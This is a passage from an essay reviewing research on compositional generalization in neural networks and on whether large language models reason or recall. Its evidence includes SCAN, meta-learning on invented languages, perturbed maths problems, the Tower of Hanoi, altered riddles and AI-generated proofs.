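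Jiajun Song, Zhuoyan Xu and Yiqiao Zhong proposed in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) that the two layers can work together because they represent words in a shared format. They tested this by intervening on the heads in pretrained models and got similar results on a copying task and three others. This is a case of parts combining inside a network to handle something new. However, copying is a modest ability, and nobody has traced in comparable detail how a network understands a familiar phrase in an unfamiliar role.

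### Do the tests leave out reasoning?

A SCAN command spells out what to do, and "jump" means the same thing in every combination. Real problems often give only the goal, and their steps interfere with one another. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that the usual tests therefore miss much of the reasoning that new combinations require.

An alternative test is a puzzle called TranSGrid. The network receives two 6 × 6 boards of digits and has to find a series of moves, such as shifting a row or rotating a small block, that turns one into the other. The largest network, with 88 million weights, solved 79.6 percent of new puzzles generated the same way as its training puzzles. It solved 55.3 percent of puzzles designed so that moves partly undo each other, and only 15.8 percent of the hardest third of those.

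Qi and colleagues then made the puzzles more like SCAN. When the moves affected separate parts of the board, the network's score returned to 78.4 percent. When they gave it every move except the last, it scored only 65.3 percent on its first answer, and came close to the ordinary level only when one correct answer in eight attempts was enough. There is therefore better evidence that the task is hard because the steps interact than because the network has to find them.

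The lowest figure also needs careful interpretation, because the hardest puzzles used 9 to 12 moves while training stopped at 9, so most of them were longer than anything the network had practised. The network did badly on shorter puzzles too, but it had to produce the moves without testing any on the board. Few people could plan eight interacting moves that way. Qi and colleagues are right that SCAN leaves out planning, but their results don't show that a system that can test its moves would have the same trouble.

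### Which tests are fair?

A network trained only on sentences where phrases like "the cake on the plate" are objects might learn that such phrases can only be objects. That would be wrong but not unreasonable, because some English words are restricted this way. For example, we say "Noah saw him" but not "him saw Noah". The training sentences in COGS fit both this rule and the one the experimenters intended, which allows such phrases to be subjects too.

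Atticus Geiger and colleagues tried to exclude such cases in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019). They call a test fair if a simple learner, which records what each operation does to each kind of input, could learn the task perfectly from the training data. By this standard, the new phrase structures in COGS are unfair. Moisio and colleagues object that the standard is too strict, because people readily understand long and unusual phrases as subjects, even if they have never seen them used that way.

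Both sides have a point. People do manage this, but they have learned from years of experience with English that almost anything that can be an object can also be a subject. A network trained only on COGS has little evidence for that rule, and the extra kinds of noun phrase probably helped because they supplied some. On this reading, the early failures showed that networks don't start with the right assumptions for learning from a small set of sentences. That is a weaker conclusion than saying they can't combine parts.

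Which rule a network learns can also depend on luck. *Memorize or generalize?* (2018) reports on 7,000 small recurrent networks trained to apply lookup tables one after another. Only 5.55 percent got more than 90 percent of new combinations right. Restarting training a thousand times from initial weights that had once led to perfect generalization did not improve the odds. A single training run is therefore weak evidence of what a type of network will usually learn, and a failed run doesn't rule out that it can generalize.

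Pretrained language models, which learn from much richer data, handle the COGS subjects easily, but that data also includes many English sentences with subjects of that kind. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) point out in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* that nobody can be sure a combination is new to a model trained on so much text.

One proposed test shows a model all the data and asks it to write a program that captures the rule. In the task used, each letter of a four-letter string determined four squares of a grid. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 95.7 out of 100 when each letter controlled one row, but 0.7 when the squares were scattered at random. Its programs for the scattered squares were almost always correct, but they scored badly because they mostly listed the sixteen cases one by one. The test avoids the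 problem of leaked combinations, but it measures whether a model looks for a compact rule as much as whether it could find one.

A cleaner solution would be to give a network broad experience of combining things while controlling exactly what it is trained on. Lake and Baroni suggested this in their first SCAN paper, and in 2023 they tried it by training a network on many small artificial languages in turn.

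## Did training for composition answer Fodor and Pylyshyn?

A network trained on a single artificial language gets little practice at using new words. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network on 100,000 small languages so that it practised learning new words and combining them with others. They used an ordinary transformer with no built-in grammar, and wrote in *Nature* that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Critics have since tested the same network on the same task and concluded that the challenge has not been met.

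### An invented language

In the language of the main test, four words each stand for a coloured disc, and three others say what to do with the discs around them. Suppose "dax" is red, "wif" is green, "lug" is blue and "zup" is yellow. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, give the other three words English names:

| Word | English name | What it does | Example |
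|---|---|---|---|
| fep | thrice | Repeats the disc before it three times | "dax fep" is RED RED RED |
| blicket | surround | Puts the disc before it on both sides of the disc after it | "wif blicket dax" is GREEN RED GREEN |
| kiki | after | Works out both sides, then writes the right-hand side first | "dax kiki lug" is BLUE RED |

"After" applies last. The query "wif blicket zup kiki zup fep" therefore means "green surround yellow, after, yellow thrice", and we can solve it in three steps:

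1. The left-hand side, "green surround yellow", gives GREEN YELLOW GREEN.
2. The right-hand side, "yellow thrice", gives YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW.
3. "After" puts the right-hand side first, so the answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW GREEN YELLOW GREEN.

In the study examples, "zup" appears only on its own, as "jump" did in SCAN's training data. Anyone answering the query has to work out the rules from examples with other colours and then apply them to yellow.

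### What the network practised

Lake and Baroni joined the query and up to 14 study examples into one input, with the query first and special symbols separating the examples. The network, with about 1.4 million weights, then output the discs. Each set of examples and queries from one language is called an episode.

The language changed from one episode to the next. "Lug" might mean blue in one episode and be a rule in another, where "x lug y" could mean y x y x x. Memorizing meanings was therefore no use, and to do well the network had to work out what each word meant from the examples in that episode. This is *meta-learning*, or training on many small tasks so that the network can learn a new one from a few examples. The final test used a language whose combination of rules had not appeared in training, and the network learned it only from the examples in its input, with its weights fixed.

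Without this practice, the same kind of transformer failed every query in all ten runs when Lake and Baroni trained it in the usual way on just the 14 study examples. When they adapted the practice to SCAN by shuffling the meanings of its words between episodes, accuracy on new combinations with "jump" rose from under 1 percent to 99.8 percent. But the network still failed on all of SCAN's longer commands and on every COGS sentence with a new phrase structure.

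### People, the network and GPT-4

For the human comparison, Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people online and kept the 25 who passed their attention checks. They learned each rule from two examples and then saw examples that combined the rules. All the examples stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to rely on memory when they answered new queries. They gave exactly the right discs 80.7 percent of the time, and 72.5 percent of the time when the answer was longer than any they had studied. Random guessing would get a two-disc answer right 2.8 percent of the time. A common mistake was to turn every word into one disc, as if the language had no rules.

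The network scored 82.4 percent when it picked answers at random according to the probabilities it assigned them, and 100 percent when it always gave its most probable answer. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 58 percent, according to Scientific American's *New Training Method Helps AI Generalize like People Do*. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

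The close match between 82.4 and 80.7 percent is less impressive because Lake and Baroni replaced a fifth of the training answers with human-like mistakes, choosing that share to fit the accuracy they had measured in people. The perfect score is better evidence of systematicity, but it covered only ten queries and came from the best of ten training runs, which averaged 92.9 percent.

Paul Smolensky, who had proposed tensor products as the connectionist answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, said in Live Science's *In a 1st, AI neural network captures 'critical aspect of human intelligence'* that nobody had really succeeded before in training a network to be fully compositional, but that this network could not generalize to new types of sentences.

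### A hundred new queries

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested whether the network was systematic even with familiar types of sentences. They took the version trained only on correct answers, kept the study examples, and used Lake and Baroni's code to generate 100 random queries. They ran each query with every pairing of words and colours. The network answered 51 of the queries correctly under every pairing, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

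One of the failures was the query worked through above, in which one colour surrounds the held-out colour. In the original test, the network had correctly answered a nearly identical query, "yellow surround yellow, after, yellow thrice". When the first colour was different, it was right in only 46 percent of 4,320 pairings. Another 24 percent of its answers fitted a different grouping of the words, in which "surround" applies to everything that follows it. The remaining 30 percent fitted no grouping.

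Accuracy on this query also depended on which colour the study examples had held back:

| Held-out colour | Correct, study examples in fixed order | Correct, study examples shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 62% | 73% |
| Blue | 56% | 60% |
| Red | 54% | 76% |
| Purple | 50% | 69% |
| Pink | 38% | 67% |
| Yellow | 16% | 41% |

The rules are no harder to apply to yellow than to green, so the 24 queries with mixed results are stronger evidence against systematicity than the 25 that always failed. If a query fails under every pairing, the network may be misapplying the rules consistently, as a person might. But systematicity requires the network to treat the colours as interchangeable, and it isn't doing that if it answers a query correctly with green and incorrectly with yellow.

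### Repeating once, four times and nine times

Goodale and Mascarenhas next changed the number of times the rule "thrice" repeated a disc. In training, every rule had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat a disc any number of times in that range, though less reliably as the number grew. It could not learn to repeat a disc once or nine times. It failed even when the query was one of the study examples and it only had to copy the answer from its input.

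The failure at nine is the least surprising of these, because no answer in training had been longer than eight discs. Length may also explain some of the decline within the range. For example, replacing "thrice" with "eight times" in "yellow surround yellow, after, yellow thrice" gives an answer of eleven discs. The failure at one is more surprising, because the network had produced single discs in training, where every colour word stands for one. However, no rule in training had left a disc unchanged.

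In a further experiment, Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, and it could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times. The network had practised both shorter and longer answers, so length does not explain the failure. It seems to have learned a set of separate repetition rules instead of the general idea of repeating something n times, which is close to what Descartes expected of machines.

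### The case for the defence

Lake and Baroni conceded part of this in 2023, when they wrote that meta-learning works if practice makes a new episode similar to the training episodes, even if the query is new. They said they did not expect it to help when the episode itself was out of distribution. The failures at one and nine confirm that limit. But the 100 random queries used the same rules and study examples as Lake and Baroni's own test, so the limit applies much less well to the failures on those queries.

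Lake also suggested directly to the critics that they shuffle the study examples, in case the fixed order had confused the network. Shuffling raised accuracy on the query from 46 to 64 percent and improved it for every held-out colour. He was right that the order mattered, but it shouldn't matter to a systematic learner.

A stronger point for the defence is that nobody has given the new queries to people, as Goodale and Mascarenhas admit. They strongly suspect that people would do better, but argue that the method's supporters should be the ones to test this. People got about a fifth of the original queries wrong, and many would probably struggle with "green surround yellow, after, yellow thrice". They might well choose the other grouping too. But it is much harder to believe that they would do three times worse when the held-out colour was yellow, or that someone who could repeat a disc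 three times and five times could not repeat it four times.

The conditions also gave people an advantage, because they could rearrange their discs and check a guess against the examples before moving on. The network produced its answer directly and couldn't first test a rule it had inferred. A network that could write out its working might avoid some of these errors, so the errors don't show how every transformer would perform with the same language.

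Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, make a broader case for the method. They argue that researchers had underestimated networks by testing them on skills that their training never rewarded. For example, networks are known for forgetting an old task when they train on a new one. Ordinary training scores a network only on the current task, so it does not penalize forgetting. When Irie and colleagues trained a network on many sequences of tasks and scored it on all the tasks at the end of each sequence, it learned to remember the earlier ones. Irie and Lake argue that a similar change of incentive made Lake and Baroni's network more systematic.

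Independent work supports the basic finding. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a meta-trained network handled combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its study examples. Like people, it did better when similar trials came in blocks than when they were mixed.

This is a good account of why practice helps, but Irie and Lake themselves expect that a network trained to break some problems into steps will probably fail to do so with very different problems. Somebody also has to design the practice episodes. Large language models may be an exception, because ordinary text often introduces a new idea and soon uses it again in a new phrase, which provides practice without anyone designing it. But these models learn from trillions of words, while children learn from millions. Irie and Lake know of no successful meta-learning model whose training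 resembles a child's experience.

### Behaviour or explanation?

Goodale and Mascarenhas think that even a perfect score would not have answered the challenge, because Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for an explanation and Lake and Baroni reported mainly on behaviour.

The objection is right about what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked, but training can partly explain systematicity. If a network treats one word differently from the others, it makes errors in many episodes, and training adjusts the weights to reduce them. This explains why a network tends to become systematic without anyone designing it to be. It doesn't explain why a network *must* be systematic, and the results for yellow show that training can leave some of these errors uncorrected.

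Another part of the explanation has to come from inside the network. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, trained a smaller transformer on a similar task, in which it got 98 percent of new episodes right, and traced how it found the answers. Suppose the study examples say that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and that "A S D" gives pink red, because S swaps the two sides. The query is "B S A". The network then works roughly like this:

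1. It marks each colour with the position of its symbol in the query. Blue gets "first" because B comes first, and red gets "third" because A comes third.
2. It works out where the colours in the example came from. In "A S D", pink belongs to the third symbol and red to the first, so the pattern is third, then first.
3. It follows that pattern with the marked colours. The colour marked "third" is red and the one marked "first" is blue, so it writes red blue.

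The same steps work whichever symbols fill the positions. When Tang and colleagues disabled the parts that mark positions, the later stages lost the information about position, so those parts had been supplying it.

This comes much closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, because it explains why a network that can answer "B S A" can usually answer "A S B". They could reply that the network merely implements a classical machine, since it handles symbols according to their positions. But they would then be conceding that training can build such a machine without an engineer designing it. However, the circuit comes from a different network on a simpler task, and nobody has shown that the network Goodale and Mascarenhas tested works the same way. That network's trouble with yellow suggests that any such mechanism in it is imperfect.

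### The same training on spatial puzzles

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended Lake and Baroni's method from invented words to coloured shapes on a 10-by-10 grid, in puzzles inspired by a test of Chollet's. In one puzzle, an object's shape meant that it should turn clockwise, its colour meant that it should move right, and the presence of a second object meant that it should grow to the left. The network saw twelve study examples of these changes, singly and in pairs, and then had to apply all three at once. The meanings changed from puzzle to puzzle, and the test used sets of three changes that had not occurred together in training.

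A network with 5.7 million weights solved 78 percent of the test puzzles and averaged 87 percent across four ways of dividing the data. Three general-purpose language models from 2024 and early 2025 did much worse. GPT-4o solved 1.0 percent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 2.7 percent, and o3-mini, on a low reasoning setting, solved 0.5 percent.

The comparison reflects practice more than the language models' general ability. The small network had trained on more than 80,000 puzzles of this kind, unlike the language models. An 8-billion-weight model that had won a 2024 competition on Chollet's puzzles solved only 0.7 percent of the test puzzles at first. After further training on the study examples from those puzzles, it solved 78 percent, the same as the small network.

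The small network also depended heavily on training examples that combined the changes in pairs. When training left out the pairs but kept the single changes, its average fell from 87 to 21 percent. When training left out the single changes instead, it fell only to 75 percent. The network was evidently much better at extending a combination it had been trained on than at building one from its parts. Mondorf and colleagues then allowed more kinds of movement, growth and colour change, and a network trained on these richer puzzles solved 88 percent. So the method can cover a wider range of changes when training does, but the test still used only kinds of change that were in the training.

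In both the puzzles and the invented languages, networks learned to combine things in ways they had not seen, which a table of training examples could not do. Descartes and Fodor would have been wrong to deny that networks could do this. But the skill was narrower than the rules it was meant to capture, and a good score on one set of queries did not show where it would fail. Goodale and Mascarenhas found the failure at length four because they controlled the training data and could leave that length out, which is rarely possible with a large language model.

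## Do large language models reason or recall?

To test whether a large language model is reasoning or recalling, researchers usually take a familiar problem, change it or make it longer, and check whether the model can still solve it. If the model fails on a new version that needs the same reasoning, it was probably relying on similar problems in its training data.

Critics who draw this conclusion usually mean that models recombine what they have seen instead of reasoning, not that they look up whole answers. For example, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) suggested in *GSM-Symbolic* that a model matches a question to similar reasoning steps in its training data and reproduces them without properly understanding the concepts.

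### Learning to multiply

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested large language models on long multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. These tasks break down into small steps, so researchers can make them harder by adding more steps of the same kind. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell almost to zero on larger problems.

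Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training included the written working. People who have learned long multiplication also make more mistakes with longer numbers, but they don't have to relearn the method for each length.

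Shortcuts explained some of the partly correct answers. For example, a model can find the first and last digits of 347 × 286 = 99,242 without doing the full multiplication. Rounding both numbers to 300 suggests that the product begins with 9, and it must end in 2 because 7 × 6 = 42. Dziri and colleagues predicted which shortcuts of this kind the models would learn, and found them in the models' answers. When the models multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, 82.3 percent of their correct final answers came after working that contained at least one mistake, so they can't have relied on the working alone.

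This is good evidence that the models of 2023 used shortcuts, but it is weaker evidence about *reasoning models*, which companies train through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Two later tests included reasoning models.

### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues began with GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In other versions they added further conditions that changed the answer, or a clause that looked relevant but made no difference. They tested 25 models, including these four:

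| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two further conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |

New names and numbers made little difference to the stronger models. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that most models did significantly worse on the new versions, but critics objected to their statistical test. Mirzadeh's team accepts that the drop is not significant under the critics' assumptions.

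Adding irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, a small reasoning model, both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another problem, o1-preview had to work out a shopping bill at today's prices. The problem included the detail that prices had been 10 percent lower last year, and the model took 10 percent off the bill.

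The kiwi problem may look like a trick because school problems seldom include unneeded numbers. Some children would probably subtract the small kiwis too, though Mirzadeh and colleagues give no human scores. The mistake about prices is harder to excuse, since the problem asked what the shopper should pay now. Both mistakes fit the idea that a model turns familiar phrases into familiar operations. This habit was already weaker in o1-preview, whose score fell 15 points when irrelevant clauses were added, compared with 32 for GPT-4o.

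### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move eight disks, we move the top seven to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the seven back onto it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

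Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with more disks their accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle hardly helped.

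Results on another puzzle suggest recall more strongly. Three actors and their three agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The solution takes only 11 crossings, but Claude usually went wrong after about four, even though it could make a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples of the river puzzle are rarer online than examples of the Tower of Hanoi.

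In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design. The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the first version of the study counted those cases as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these cases. Dropping them doesn't affect the main result, because the models were already failing with three pairs.

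Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space or chose to stop. Writing a move takes about 10 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 or 13 disks at most. Some models wrote that the pattern continued and that they would stop to keep the answer short. But the moves for eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255, so the models were making mistakes and not just stopping early.

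Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which would take 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, which is a fair objection because a model could write one from memory. But a model could fail their own test despite knowing the method, because writing out a long list of moves mainly tests whether it can keep track of the disks. Few people could write out 255 moves without a mistake.

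### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For 500 steps, the chance is less than 1 percent.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a constant error rate per move can make a model's accuracy seem to collapse suddenly as disks are added. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of a perfect answer. A model that solves seven disks 90 percent of the time would solve eight disks 81 percent of the time, ten disks 43 percent and twelve disks only 3 percent.

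Small slips at a constant rate probably explain part of what Shojaee and colleagues found, but not all of it. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same point however many disks there are. But Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Small slips also can't explain why it failed so early in the river puzzle.

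Dziri and colleagues used the argument to suggest that transformers may be inherently limited on long problems. Their proofs allow for some recovery from errors. Let ε be the chance of going wrong at a step, c the chance at each later step of getting back on track, and sₙ the chance of being on track after n steps. Then:

sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

Over many steps, sₙ approaches c/(c + ε). With ε = 0.01 and no recovery (c = 0), it falls to 37 percent after 100 steps and keeps falling towards zero, but if c is 0.09, it settles at 90 percent however long the task is. Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is tiny because a wrong intermediate result leads to the right answer only by luck. That assumption is reasonable for a model that never checks its work, but a model that does, and redoes faulty steps, can have a much higher c.

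Checking each step before continuing also reduces errors. If a check catches nine out of ten errors and the model redoes those steps, the error rate per step falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. The chance of getting all 100 steps right then rises from 37 to about 90 percent.

Assuming that errors are independent can also understate how often a model solves long problems. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine problems out of ten, but gets 10 percent of the steps wrong on the tenth. It gets 99 percent of steps right on average, yet it solves about 90 percent of 100-step problems because its errors are concentrated in the other 10 percent.

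Errors are harder to catch when a model is likely to repeat them while checking its work. If it wrongly leaves small kiwis out of a total, it will probably subtract them again when it checks the sum. Checking therefore helps much more with slips than with misunderstandings of the problem.

### Riddles with the trick removed

These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with riddles changed so that the obvious answer was correct. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the answer is that three days have passed.

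Each of nine models answered 30 riddles and their 30 altered versions ten times. A hundred adults at Princeton University answered three of each kind. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40 percent of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word, to find out which riddles it had memorized.

| | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Original riddles recited almost word for word |
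|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 46.6% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.4% | 38.0% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 51.5% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.1% | 53.4% | 3% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | Not tested |

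Human participants did better on the altered riddles, while the models did better on the originals. About 91 percent of the models' mistakes on altered riddles came from answering as if there were a trick when there wasn't. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to get the original right and the altered version wrong. This is some of the clearest evidence that recall can interfere with reasoning in recent models.

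The test doesn't show that memorizing a riddle always prevents a model from solving an altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many of the riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but got three times as many altered ones right. Fascendini and colleagues ran every model without extended reasoning and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, while the people had no time limit. The test therefore compares the models' first answers with answers that people could think over. The models might have detected more of the changes if they had written out their reasoning first.

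Some of the questions also sound like trick questions. In one altered riddle, a man wins a bet that his dog can jump higher than his neighbour's fence, and the reader has to explain how. The intended answer is that the dog can jump that high, and most people still accepted it.

### Proofs in bare logic

Researchers can rule out recall more thoroughly by using problems that contain no facts about the world. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) asks models to write, check and repair proofs in abstract logic, where the symbols stand for nothing and a typical step is concluding P from "P and Q". A program checks each proof line by line. Most problems and solutions fit on a few pages, so lack of space can't explain the models' failures.

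The test covered 24 models released since late 2024, among them GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of them do about equally well on MATH 500, a standard set of mathematics problems, but are far apart on one of the proof-writing tasks:

| Model | MATH 500 | Writing proofs in simple logic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
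| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

A high score on familiar mathematics therefore poorly predicted whether a model could reason without familiar content. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek 3.1 seem to have relied more on memory than their MATH 500 scores suggest. Recall is a much less likely explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 94 percent, because its training data was unlikely to contain these exact proofs and it had to find a valid sequence of steps for each one. On a harder proof-writing task, o3 scored 22 percent and o4-mini 6 percent, and no model has solved the hardest tasks.

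Arkoudas and Batzoglou also used a checker that ignored small slips in notation and looked for the first real error. They found that the best models often had a sound plan for a proof but carried it out badly. Models also wrote proofs containing faulty steps that they rejected when shown those steps in isolation. A model can therefore catch some of its own errors by checking each step separately, which would raise c in the equation for recovery.

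### Mathematics that nobody had written down

OpenAI released 372 new mathematical results on 6 October 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture as a claim about how hard it can be to satisfy many constraints at once, even approximately.

Suppose we have to colour a set of points, and each rule links two of them. For each colour the first point can have, the rule allows exactly one colour for the second. If all the rules can hold together, the puzzle is easy. We pick a colour for one point, follow the rules from point to point, and start again with another colour if we reach a contradiction. But if even 1 percent of the rules have to be broken, following one of those can give the wrong colours to the points we colour after it. The unique games conjecture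 implies that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which 99 percent of the rules can hold together from puzzles in which not even 1 percent can. A quick method for distinguishing them would therefore also give quick methods for a wide range of other hard problems.

Proofs in this area often encode a possible answer redundantly, so that checking a few symbols catches most errors. The standard *long code* for one of three colours, for example, lists all 2³ = 8 groups of colours and records whether the answer belongs to each. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked on the conjecture for many years. According to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called its construction recursive and alien. She had expected a proof to use a different, more natural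 code, and still thinks that such a proof may exist.

Recall can't explain this proof. Nobody had found one before, so it wasn't in the training data, and its central construction was new to a specialist who knew the earlier attempts. Aaronson mentions another result that is in some ways even harder to attribute to recall. In 2007 he and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out every possible operation of a certain kind efficiently with help from a suitable classical function. OpenAI's AI proved that it could, though most experts had expected the opposite. A model that only reproduced the literature would have been more likely to repeat the experts' guess.

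Other results came before these. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant area, though mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. That summer OpenAI's AI solved a problem about repeated quantum games. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, says he spent a couple of years on the problem as a graduate student.

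In one sense the models only recombined known ideas, but so do people when they write proofs, since every proof combines permitted steps. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem added nothing that the axioms didn't already imply, yet before it nobody knew whether the theorem was true. Recombination is compatible with reasoning, so it is more useful to ask what determines which ideas a system combines. In the altered riddles, familiar wording often determined this, whereas the ideas in a successful proof have to establish the result together.

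The write-up of the Unique Games proof seems to contain both reasoning and recall. Moshkovitz complained that it was almost unreadable, that its citations were often irrelevant, and that it mentioned earlier work without explaining why that work applied. Those passages read more like an imitation of a research paper than part of an argument, although the mathematics was correct and new.

### Where answers can be checked exactly

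The Unique Games proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. With exact checking, a method that usually fails can succeed through repeated attempts. Suppose an AI finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a thousand. In 5,000 independent attempts, it has a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one, and the checker will identify it. Without a checker, an attempt chosen at random would have a 0.1 percent chance of being correct.

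Finding a proof after many failed attempts still takes more than luck. If a proof needed 200 choices among ten options each, there would be 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences, and blind guessing would never find a correct one. To succeed even once in a thousand attempts, an AI has to choose very well. But we can't tell from published proofs how often it fails. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown said that "we did try other major problems without success" (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

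The proofs therefore show that AI systems can reason in ways that recall doesn't explain, at least where a wrong answer can be recognized with certainty. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies see combining the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics as the key to general intelligence.

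Most questions in life can't be checked this precisely. No program can determine whether a friend meant a remark as a joke, or whether a job offer is worth moving house for. A model that gives a clever answer to an altered riddle gets no signal that the plain answer was right. Many tasks fall in between and can be partly checked. A programmer can run tests, but the program may still do something its users didn't want. An engineer can load a model of a bridge until it breaks, but the real bridge may be exposed to winds that nobody thought to simulate.

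## Can models act well in situations they were not prepared for?

Descartes' second test was about acting well in circumstances nobody had planned for. Mathematics is a poor test of this, because a conjecture comes with its terms defined and its goal stated. Someone who walks into an unfamiliar workshop has to find out what the machines do by trying them, and may also have to work out what the job is.

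It is hard to put a language model in a situation it was not prepared for, because nearly every task resembles something in its training data. François Chollet tried to get around this problem with his measure of intelligence.

### Counting the practice as well as the skill

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. It argues that skill alone is a misleading measure of it, because a developer can produce a lot of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

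A fair test of how quickly someone learns has to control for what they already knew. If someone masters a card game in three hands after years of playing an almost identical one, that is very little evidence that they learn quickly.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. The doubt is reasonable, since we also call people intelligent for making good use of what they learned long ago. But learning efficiency is a suitable measure for Descartes' test, because prior skill is not enough in an unforeseen situation.

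### Puzzles that models could practise

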